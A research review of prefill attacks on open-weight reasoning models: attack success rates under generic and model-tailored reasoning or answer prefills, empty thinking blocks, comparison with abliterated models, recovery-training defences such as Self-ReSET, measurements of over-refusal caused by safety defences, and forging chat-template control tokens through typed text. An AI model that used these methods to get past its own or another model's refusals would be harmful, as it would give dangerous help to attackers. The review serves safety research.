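Two guard models scored each response. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much the response would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the researchers rescaled this rating to 0–1. Qwen3Guard returned a yes-or-no label, which counted as 1 or 0. An attack counted as successful only if the lower of the two scores was at least 0.8. This rule excludes vague compliance and any response that only one guard rated as seriously harmful.

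Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of prefill kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. The survey's two main measures are

ASR_any = share of requests r for which S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one a and v

ASR_best = maximum over a of the share of requests r for which S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one v

ASR_any is the success rate of an attacker who tries all 115 prefills. ASR_best is the success rate of one who tries only the five variants of the most effective kind. If one kind of prefill works only on the first of two requests and another works only on the second, ASR_any is 100% but ASR_best is 50%. ASR_best still slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the researchers picked the best kind after seeing the results.

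The table gives both measures in percent for large models on ClearHarm. The columns without a prefill use the same number of attempts as those with one, either 115 in all or the best group of five. For GPT-OSS-120B, the thinking block was empty in every column and the prefill went at the start of the answer.

| Model | No prefill, best five | No prefill, any of 115 | Prefill, best kind | Prefill, any of 115 |
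|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (May 2025 version) | 53.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, empty thinking block | 14.5 | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
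| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |

R1 and the two Llama models often complied without a prefill if asked enough times, so prefilling mainly reduced the number of attempts an attacker needed. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct rarely complied without a prefill and nearly always did with one, so their ordinary refusal rates were almost no help in predicting how they would respond to prefilling. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the only model in the table for which no single kind of generic prefill worked on most requests.

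Larger models were again not reliably more resistant. ASR_any was about 25% for both GPT-OSS models under a reasoning prefill and 97% to 98% for every Llama 3 Instruct model from 1 to 405 billion parameters. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, ASR_any rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

ASR_best is more useful than ASR_any for comparing model sizes, because ASR_any is close to 100% for most models. Under a reasoning prefill, ASR_best fell from 81.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 55.3% for the 14B version, but it was 81.6% again for the 32B version. Parameter count alone therefore does not explain the 14B model's lower rate.

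### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the thinking block for most of the reasoning models. Successful attacks on R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking usually produced harmful text almost entirely within that block. The model then closed the block and often refused in its final answer.

Struppek and colleagues counted such responses as successes and didn't report a separate ASR for the final answers, so their high ASRs for these models don't show that the final answers were usually harmful. In Li and colleagues' tests with a reasoning prefill, Qwen3-32B's answers were unsafe half as often as its reasoning.

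Reasoning is also harder to judge than an answer, and the two guards often classified it differently. The next table shows ASR_any on ClearHarm under each guard alone and when a single response must satisfy both.

| Model and condition | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, no prefill | 3.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, reasoning prefill | 95.5 | 100.0 | 75.4 |
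| GPT-OSS-120B, no prefill | 7.8 | 46.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning prefill | 40.2 | 84.4 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, empty block, no prefill | 30.7 | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, empty block, answer prefill | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking looks fairly robust only under the joint rule, which requires the guards to agree that a response is seriously harmful. Each guard alone flagged at least one such response for more than 95% of the requests, but for about a quarter of requests they never flagged the same response. The model's lead over the others is therefore less certain than the main results suggest.

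Qwen3Guard also flagged ordinary GPT-OSS-120B responses to 46.9% of the requests as harmful, compared with 7.8% for the other guard. The gap almost disappeared when the thinking block was empty, which suggests that Qwen3Guard was flagging the model's reasoning about harmful requests. Li and colleagues noticed the same weakness. The results below use the joint rule, which corrects for much of this.

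### An empty thinking block on GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS resisted reasoning prefills much better than the other models. GPT-OSS-120B gave a harmful response at least once in 115 attempts for only about 45 of the 179 requests (25%). Usually the model briefly explained why the request was not allowed, closed the thinking block and refused.

Struppek and colleagues then emptied the thinking block and placed the prefill at the start of the final answer. ASR_any rose to 99.4% for the 20B model and 100% for the 120B model. The harmful responses were long, averaging 1,754 tokens. GPT-OSS's resistance to compliant prefills therefore depended on being able to reason before answering.

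The results for early closure without a prefill support the same conclusion. The table shows the effect of early closure alone on ASR_any and the combined effect of early closure and prefilling on ASR_best, in percent on ClearHarm.

| Model | No prefill, block open (any) | No prefill, block closed (any) | Reasoning prefill (best) | Early closure and answer prefill (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 40.2 | 7.8 | 55.3 | 89.4 |
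| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 | 8.9 | 81.6 | 91.1 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 74.9 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 72.1 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 77.1 | 8.4 | 86.6 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (May 2025 version) | 83.2 | 14.0 | 96.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6 | 29.6 | 17.3 | 90.5 |

Early closure alone made most Qwen3 and R1 models safer, as *SAFECHAIN* had found for the distilled R1 models, but it made GPT-OSS less safe. The effect on GPT-OSS was smaller on StrongReject, where the 120B model's ASR rose from 0.3% to 6.4% and the 20B model's stayed at 0.6%.

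The contrast fits how the models use the thinking block. Qwen3 and R1 often write harmful material there, whereas GPT-OSS uses it to check the request. The smallest distilled R1 is a partial exception, because closing the block early made it safer on StrongReject but not on ClearHarm.

The last two columns show that a model that usually refuses when its reasoning is closed early can still comply when its answer is prefilled. With an empty think block and no prefill, the 32B distilled R1 produced harmful output for only 8.4% of requests, even after 115 attempts. When an answer prefill was added, the most effective kind succeeded on 92.7% of requests in five attempts.

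The newer Qwen reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next, however, largely ignored the end-of-thinking marker and reasoned anyway when Struppek and colleagues closed the thinking block before a generic prefill. This is probably because Alibaba now trains separate models for reasoning and for direct answers. The original Qwen3 was trained on examples with empty thinking blocks, which taught it to answer at once. A model trained only to reason is less likely to treat an empty block as an instruction to do so.

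### Prefills tailored to one model

The generic prefills were written without reference to the target model. To test whether the more robust models could withstand prefills closer to their own style, Struppek and colleagues studied how those models began their reasoning on borderline requests outside the test set. They then wrote a reasoning prefill each for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking that imitated the model's usual opening but led towards compliance.

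On GPT-OSS-120B, the tailored prefill had an ASR of 92.2%, about as high as the best result with an empty thinking block. The best generic reasoning prefill had an ASR of 17.3%. So having room to reason protected the model against generic text, but the model usually complied when the inserted text looked like its own completed safety check.

On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the tailored prefill raised the ASR from 32.4% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning immediately after the prefill raised it further, to 83.8%. Early closure before a generic prefill had little effect on this model, but the model could be made to answer early when the thinking block contained reasoning that resembled its own.

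Struppek and colleagues didn't optimise either prefill extensively, so these figures are not an upper limit. Tests that use only generic text can greatly underestimate a model's ASR. For GPT-OSS-120B, the 115 generic reasoning prefills produced an ASR of 25%, while a single tailored prefill produced a much higher one.

### What prefilling costs in ability

A harmful answer is less useful if the attack also makes the model less capable. Struppek and colleagues tested for this loss of capability by using similar prefills on harmless problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 Mini wrote these prefills, and each score is an average over five variants.

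An attacker can get past GPT-OSS-120B's refusals by removing its reasoning with an empty thinking block and a generic answer prefill, but this also makes the model less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 problems, and its accuracy fell by between 10 and 54 points for almost every kind of prefill. On GPQA Diamond, where it normally scored 70.3%, the average loss was 14.8 points.

The tailored prefill left the thinking block open and avoided most of this loss. Accuracy fell by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Harmful responses were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens even though many reached the 4,096-token limit. The two Qwen3-Next models also lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 under most generic prefills, except those that garbled or interrupted the text.

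The loss matters more for some requests than for others. Most requests in the survey ask for general information, which a model can often recall without extended reasoning. The weaker reasoning indicated by a poor MATH-500 score would be a bigger obstacle for someone who needed help with a complex technical problem, but the survey did not include such requests. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. They expect most to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but this is an assumption, and it is less certain for GPT-OSS with its reasoning removed.

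### Prefilled models and abliterated models

Anyone who can prefill an open-weight model locally can also download an abliterated version, if someone has published one, so Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration on three models. They sent each ClearHarm request to each abliterated model five times without a prefill. The table gives ASRs in percent, followed by how often GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled model's response to the abliterated model's.

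| Model | Best generic prefill, five attempts | Any generic prefill, 115 attempts | Abliterated, five attempts | Prefilled response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.5 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 87.2 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 7.8 |

The researchers describe the abliterated models' attack success rates as roughly equal to those of an attacker with access to every prefill. When abliteration and prefilling were each given five attempts, abliteration had the higher success rate on all three models. The difference was large on Qwen3-Next Thinking, but prefilling came close on the other two without any change to the weights.

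GPT-5.2 compared pairs of responses for clarity, completeness and depth, with each pair presented in both orders. It usually chose the prefilled version of GPT-OSS and the abliterated versions of Qwen3-Next. With tailored prefills, the prefilled Qwen3-Next Thinking won 28.5% of comparisons, up from 7.8%.

The selection of responses probably favoured prefilling. For each request, the researchers took the most helpful response from up to 115 for the prefilled model, but from only five for the abliterated one. This makes the Qwen3-Next results more striking and the preference for prefilled GPT-OSS harder to interpret. Abliteration can also damage a model's general ability, and how much depends on who edited the weights and how.

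Even if a model resisted every prefill, users could still bypass its safeguards by editing its weights or downloading an edited copy. A defence against prefilling would matter more where users can write into the model's turn but cannot replace the model, as on some hosted services.

### Why GPT-OSS ranks so differently

The two surveys largely agree about GPT-OSS, despite their different headline results. Both found that it resisted generic compliant text in an open thinking block but was much more vulnerable when the text was in the answer. Moving the text to the answer raised the 120B model's ASR from 0% to 35.2% in the Huawei survey and from 25.1% to 100% in FAR.AI's. Three differences in method explain most of the remaining gap between the surveys' results.

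The simplest difference is the number of attempts. Li and colleagues generated one response for each combination of request and insertion, while Struppek and colleagues allowed five attempts per kind of prefill and 115 in total. If each attempt had an independent 35.2% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 89% of the time. Attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, but repetition alone could turn a moderate ASR into a very high one.

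The inserted text also differed. Li and colleagues used the same reasoning-style text in both positions. When they placed it in the answer of GPT-OSS-20B, the model sometimes continued reasoning there, which led it to refuse after writing some harmful text. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of text, and an attacker needed only one to work. They also usually kept an empty thinking block before the answer, whereas Li and colleagues omitted the block. Omitting it had a modest effect when FAR.AI tested this, lowering the 120B model's ASR_best from 90.5% to 77.7%.

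Scoring is harder to compare because the surveys used different rules. The Huawei survey counted any reasoning or answer that one guard model judged unsafe, while FAR.AI's required strong, actionable help according to two guard models. The stricter rule should have lowered FAR.AI's figures, so it cannot explain why they are higher. The choice of scoring rule does affect the order of the models, as the two guards' disagreement about Qwen3-Next Thinking shows.

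A ranking shows only relative safety. GPT-OSS did better than the other models in the Huawei survey under the same text, but its attack success rate was still as high as 35.2% on one dataset. Even the safest of 32 models can fail against an attacker who can choose where to put the text, how to word it and how many times to try.

### Open-weight models released since

Neither survey covers models released later in 2026, and the measurements on those are more scattered. The clearest result is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that a prefill containing an invented safety assessment succeeded 99.6% of the time. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack.

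A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model was an easier way past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals than prefilling. The jailbreak took about 15 minutes to apply and worked every time, while developing the prefill took about 150 minutes. Fixing only the response to prefills would therefore have done little to protect this model. The tests ran through DeepSeek's own service, but the same weights are available to download, and DeepSeek can't patch copies that people already have.

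Results for the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash resemble those for GPT-OSS. Brůna and colleagues found that inserted reasoning alone never succeeded on the hosted model, but adding an answer prefill raised the ASR to between 65% and 76%. *J-Anchor* (2026) found in tests of a defence that fixed prefills also sharply increased the ASR of two small 2026 models, Gemma-4-E4B-IT and Qwen3.5-4B. The paper also includes the older Llama-3.1-8B.

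CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. This is only indirect evidence of progress against prefilling, because the finding concerns jailbreaks in general. GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-4.7, refused most direct requests in FAR.AI's survey but still had an ASR_any of 96.1% under reasoning prefills.

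## May and June 2026: whether models learn to recover or only to refuse sooner

A prefill that imitates a model's own reasoning can succeed where generic text fails, as the tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed. Training on generic text may therefore leave a model vulnerable to these imitations. RECAP usually gives a model flawed reasoning written by another model, so the model may get little practice at correcting its own mistakes. In May 2026, Self-ReSET tried to address this by training a model on the unsafe reasoning it had just produced. In June, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, questioned whether reasoning models use their thinking to reconsider a request, and found that many defences simply make models refuse more.

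### Training on a model's latest mistakes

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET, add that a fixed collection of other models' errors goes out of date because a model's own errors change during training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) makes a related argument against imitating a larger teacher model, whose safe responses may differ from those the student would naturally write.

Self-ReSET therefore collects new errors throughout training:

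1. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, with 64 prompts per training step.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels the reasoning token by token. Each label is a verdict on all the reasoning up to that token. Two non-safe labels in a row mark the reasoning as an error.
3. The software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores the request with the text up to there. The store holds 256 such prefixes and drops the oldest when it is full.
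4. Training draws on the store first and uses ordinary prompts only when the store is empty. The model continues from the stored text, finishes the reasoning and answers.
5. For a harmful request, a safe answer earns a reward of 1. For a harmless request, the answer must be safe and must not be a refusal. Anything else earns 0.

The update comes from DAPO, the reinforcement learning method that RECAP also uses. Continuations of stored prefixes never go back into the store, which prevents errors from compounding.

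Cutting at the first unsafe point gives the model a fair chance of recovering, so some of the 16 continuations are likely to earn a reward. It also makes the training task easier than an attack can be, because an attacker can supply as much unsafe reasoning as they like.

The method depends on how well the guard detects unsafe reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with GPT-4o's on 2,935 truncated pieces of reasoning. GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's unsafe labels, but the guard missed 904 of the pieces that GPT-4o labeled unsafe, or about 35%. The store therefore contains few false positives, but the model gets no targeted practice on unsafe reasoning that the guard misses.

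### Results against RECAP and supervised training

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B and 8B distilled R1 models and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The table compares Self-ReSET with ordinary reinforcement learning, RECAP and supervised training on two datasets. The first three columns of figures give safety scores on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts. The last three give the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. All values are percentages.

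| Training | R1 7B, safety | R1 8B, safety | Qwen3 8B, safety | R1 7B, harmless | R1 8B, harmless | Qwen3 8B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 91.2 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| SafeChain | 59.6 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| STAR-1 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary (DAPO) | 70.5 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 | 91.2 | 98.5 |
| RECAP | 74.9 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
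| Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET had the highest safety score on all three models without causing the over-refusal that STAR-1 did. On Fortress, the set of expert-written jailbreaks, it beat RECAP by 6 to 15 points. Its advantage was smaller on plain harmful requests, where STAR-1 did as well or better in several comparisons. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose slightly for all three models.

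The comparison with RECAP is less reliable than it looks in the table. RECAP's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it and used Self-ReSET's all-or-nothing reward instead of RECAP's graded ones. If their version was weaker than the original, the reported gap between the two methods is larger than it should be.

The results also don't fully fit the argument about other models' errors. The 7B distilled R1 wrote the unsafe prefixes for the rebuilt RECAP, so RECAP trained that model on its own errors, collected before training. Self-ReSET still beat RECAP by 16 points on WildJailbreak for that model. For the 8B model, which RECAP trained on the 7B model's errors, the gap was less than two points. The source of the prefixes can't explain this pattern. Fresh prefixes, an earlier cut or more practice on failures may matter more.

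### Unsafe openings of different lengths

Zhang and colleagues then collected unsafe reasoning that the models had written in response to WildJailbreak prompts and used it as reasoning prefills. The prefills ranged from the first 50 tokens to the full reasoning. The table gives the safety scores, in percent, for the shortest and longest prefills.

| Training | R1 7B, 50 tokens | R1 7B, full | R1 8B, 50 tokens | R1 8B, full | Qwen3 8B, 50 tokens | Qwen3 8B, full |
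|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary (DAPO) | 31.3 | 11.5 | 52.8 | 22.0 | 56.6 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 | 14.5 | 72.4 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 39.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

The results for Qwen3-8B are the best evidence that a model can learn to recover. Given a full unsafe trace, it almost never recovered before Self-ReSET training, but it answered safely 81% of the time afterward. The 7B model still gave unsafe answers to 60% of the requests when given a full trace.

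These scores are far below the 98% that RECAP's developers reported when flawed reasoning filled the whole thinking block. Their test used plain harmful requests, whereas this one combines unsafe reasoning with a jailbreak prompt that had already misled the model. An attacker can easily do the same.

For each base model, the percentages are consistent with testing every training method on the same set of between 106 and 131 prefills. The prefills therefore probably came from the untrained models, and training may have removed the errors they imitate. An attacker with the weights could collect new errors from the trained model instead.

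Zhang and colleagues also tested H-CoT, which hides the harm in invented reasoning. Self-ReSET raised the safety score to 23.5% on the 7B model and 37% on the 8B, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP, but most of the attacks still succeeded. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues had measured about 50% for RECAP on other models, so the score depends heavily on the model and the test set-up.

### A refusal that is predictable from the first token

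Ri and colleagues studied reasoning without any inserted text. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones that resemble them. They classified each final answer as a refusal or not by a vote of four guard models.

In their first experiment, Ri and colleagues tested whether they could already detect when thinking begins if a model would eventually refuse. As a model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers, the token's hidden representation, which also reflects the text before it. They took this list from the model's last layer at the first token of the thinking block and trained a probe, here a simple linear classifier, to predict the outcome from it. They tested the probe only on requests it had not seen.

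The probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen case that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A second probe, given only the model's first word, did little better than chance.

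The probe shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. By the first thinking token, the model has processed the whole request, and refusal rates vary widely between kinds of request. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless requests in the OR-Bench test set but only 3% of those in CoCoNot. A probe that only recognised the kind of request would therefore beat chance on the harmless requests. The first-word control does not rule this out, because the first word carries almost no information about the request.

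### How often later thinking changes the answer

To find out what the thinking itself contributes, Ri and colleagues cut traces short. For each request they sampled eight reasoning traces and truncated them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length. From each truncated trace they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, the trace's score is

4q(1 − q)

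and the average over traces is the continuation variance. Suppose two of the eight answers are refusals. Then q is 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75. The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If every answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875.

For all four models, the average was below 0.2 after 20% of the thinking and fell further as the traces got longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that the first fifth of the reasoning largely determines the outcome and that the rest mostly completes it.

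This measure gives the same score to a model that never recovers and one that always does. When a trace starts badly, the score is 0 whether all eight answers refuse (q = 1) or all eight comply (q = 0). Low variance means that the opening makes the outcome predictable, whether good or bad. An average can also hide exceptions, since 0.2 could mean that one trace in five splits evenly and the others not at all.

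Two further experiments support the conclusion more directly. In one, Ri and colleagues compared the majority outcome over 32 answers with thinking on and off. Thinking left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 complied more, and GPT-OSS refused more. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS results match the effects of early closure in FAR.AI's survey.

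In the other experiment, three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from the point just before each switch and 100 from the point just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a switch had an effect, it almost always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real reconsideration occurs, but rarely.

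### Nine defences and the harder test of over-refusal

Ri and colleagues next applied nine defences to the same four models. Three of the defences add text or checks while the model runs, and the other six change its weights. The table gives the ASR on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones, both in percent, for two of the models.

| Defence | What it does | Qwen3 8B, ASR | Qwen3 8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS 20B, ASR | GPT-OSS 20B, over-refusal |
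|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| SafePath-ZS | Supplies SAFEPATH's safety phrase without training | 68.2 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| PSR | Checks the text at intervals and rewrites harmful stretches | 86.9 | 6.1 | 29.8 | 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | Inserts safety reminders during thinking | 80.8 | 11.0 | 21.3 | 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | Trains on 1,000 examples of safe reasoning | 41.0 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
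| SafeKey | Adds training on the sentence that turns the reasoning towards safety | 56.3 | 28.0 | 71.0 | 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | Trains the model to assess harm early | 57.0 | 37.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| *ThinkSafe* | Trains on the model's own safe responses | 30.9 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| RAPO | Rewards safety reasoning that fits the level of risk | 34.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 67.5 |
| STAIR | Trains on preferred reasoning steps | 53.8 | 45.3 | 26.4 | 68.6 |

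None of the 36 combinations of model and defence improved both figures, and over-refusal rose in 32 of them. In most comparisons, the inference-time defences also made the reasoning switch sides less often, so they did not produce more deliberation. Some training recipes damaged a model they had not been designed for. For example, after training on STAR-1, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 72% of harmful requests, up from 27%.

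The tests show that many safety methods reduce one kind of error but increase another. They did not include RECAP, Self-ReSET or AdvChain, the three methods that train a model to continue from bad reasoning and correct it, so they do not show whether recovery training has the same problem.

These results do cast doubt on how Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal. GPT-OSS-20B refused only 8% of the harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 58% on OR-Bench. STAR-1 gives a closer comparison, because both groups used it to train Qwen3-8B. The trained model's over-refusal rate was 12.4% on XSTest in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 45.5% on the harder mix used by Ri and colleagues. Self-ReSET's rate of 3.6% on XSTest shows that Qwen3-8B did not learn to refuse everything, but its rate on borderline requests could be much higher.

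The two groups also define a successful attack differently. Ri and colleagues count any answer that is not a refusal, while Zhang and colleagues count only unsafe answers. That may help explain why untrained Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 86% on WildJailbreak in one study and 44% in the other.

### Other evidence on deliberation

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found much the same pattern in natural reasoning. Most traces stayed safe throughout, and those that explored harmful ideas tended not to return to safe reasoning. The paper argues that a model needs to explore risky readings of ambiguous requests and then recover, because avoiding those readings altogether leads to needless refusals.

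*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) reports more mixed results from comparing reasoning models with ordinary chat models in the same five families. Each model's score is its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Reasoning did not improve this score in four families, but in the fifth, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.54. Models made the right decision about 81% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests when their reasoning covered both sides. When the reasoning presented the decision as obvious, they were right on 97% of the harmless requests but only 61% of the harmful ones.

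That paper attributes R1's advantage to reinforcement learning, because a 32B model trained only to imitate R1's reasoning scored 0.20 lower than R1 in a separate comparison. If that is right, rewarding good outcomes might produce useful deliberation where imitation does not, which would favour methods such as RECAP and Self-ReSET. But R1 is about 20 times the size of the 32B model and has a different base model, so the gap may not come from the training method.

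Another approach is to improve the early decision that models already make. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained models to refuse harmful requests sooner, before reasoning about them. The models learned to copy the decisions of a safer model, such as the same model with thinking off. On StrongReject, the attack success rate against the 7B distilled R1 fell from 66.0% to 5.4%. A reasoning prefill tests a different skill, because the attacker has already started the reasoning that the model learned to avoid.

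### What would count as recovery

Zhang and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of responses with unsafe reasoning that still end in a safe answer. Self-ReSET had a higher rate than both RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because each model is scored on its own unsafe reasoning. If a model's reasoning seldom becomes severely unsafe, most of its cases may be mild ones, which are easier to recover from. The definition also counts a response as a recovery if the reasoning gives harmful details and only the answer refuses. Such a refusal does not protect against a local user, who can read the thinking block.

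One Self-ReSET example shows how hard it is to separate recovery from early caution. The request asks for a puzzle whose solution is a way to fool a breathalyser. After Self-ReSET training, the 8B model's reasoning starts by describing the request as concerning, then suggests that the user may be a student, and finally returns to the concern before the model refuses. That return looks like recovery, but the same concern was already in the opening lines. In a second example, the trained model's reasoning never becomes unsafe. Self-ReSET may therefore teach both recovery and early caution, and its overall safety scores don't show how much each contributes.

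A stricter test would measure what further reasoning adds. For a harmful request x and an unsafe opening u, it would calculate

gain = P(refusal | x, u, more reasoning) − P(refusal | x, u, immediate answer)

If a model refuses 10% of the time when it must answer at once and 85% of the time after reasoning further, the extra reasoning has produced the recovery, a gain of 75 points. If it already refuses 98% of the time when it must answer at once, the gain can't exceed two points. RECAP's 8B model is close to the second case, since it answered safely 98% of the time after flawed reasoning in a closed block.

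The test would also need harmless requests with overcautious openings, because otherwise a model that refuses every request would look robust. RECAP and AdvChain train on such openings. Self-ReSET stores only unsafe reasoning, so it doesn't directly train a model to abandon needless caution. Ri and colleagues nearly measured the gain by comparing answers before and after a switch, but they did not apply this comparison to models with recovery training.

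### From natural reasoning to forced prefixes

The model under test wrote all of Ri and colleagues' truncated traces, so the request and the early reasoning usually pointed to the same answer. A prefill can make them conflict. Low variance in natural reasoning could mean that the early text determines the answer, in which case an attacker who writes that text controls the answer. Or the request could determine both the early text and the answer, in which case replacing the text might matter less.

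Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tested this by supplying safe openings. Forcing a single safety-related token at the start of the output cut the ASR on StrongReject from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B distilled R1 and from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B. The opening therefore affects the answer rather than merely predicting it. Safe openings also increased over-refusal. SAFEPATH's full phrase raised the 8B model's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4%. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) likewise found that redirecting a few early steps was usually enough to keep the later ones safe.

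The rest of the reasoning also affects whether a model refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in the 8B distilled R1 by altering its internal activations. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the model's original reasoning and in 70% when they removed it, so the written reasoning was helping to sustain the refusal. When the model rewrote its reasoning under the altered activations, 94% of refusals were reversed. When they then restored the normal activations but kept the rewritten reasoning, about half of that effect remained.

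Reasoning text can therefore transfer a decision to comply to an otherwise unaltered model, which is also how a reasoning prefill works. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who writes the opening will often determine whether a model without recovery training complies. Training can reduce that influence, as Qwen3-8B's improvement under Self-ReSET shows. However, that improvement has not yet been tested against a prefill written to resemble the trained model's own completed safety check, the kind of text that bypassed GPT-OSS-120B's safeguards.

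## October 2025 to September 2026: template tokens, hosted services and where the text is inserted

In the recovery training and surveys described so far, the attacker can write directly into the model's turn. Many customers of hosted services can't do that, and neither can anyone who reaches a model only through a web page or document. What they can do depends on how the server turns text into tokens and which parts of the sequence the provider lets customers fill in.

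### When typed text becomes a control token

A tokenizer converts text into token numbers. Chat tokenizers typically search the text for the strings that stand for control tokens, replace each one with its reserved number, and then split the rest into ordinary tokens. The server usually tokenizes the template and messages together, so a marker typed by a user produces the same token as an identical marker from the template.

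The server could instead encode the typed characters as ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-character Qwen3 marker that can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both convert back to the same characters, so a conversation log looks the same either way. Only the reserved token marked real message boundaries during the model's training.

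Let C be the set of reserved tokens that a template uses, and E(t) the tokens that the tokenizer produces from a text t. Nobody can forge a control token through text if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) checked this condition on 256 chat tokenizers from the most downloaded open-weight models, and all of them failed. The usual remedy is a setting that encodes special tokens as ordinary text, but 56.6% still failed with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has labelled as special, and many developers don't label the markers for tool use and the thinking block that way. These markers got through most often. With the setting on, 84.7% of Qwen's tokenizers and 72.2% of DeepSeek's failed, but none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's did.

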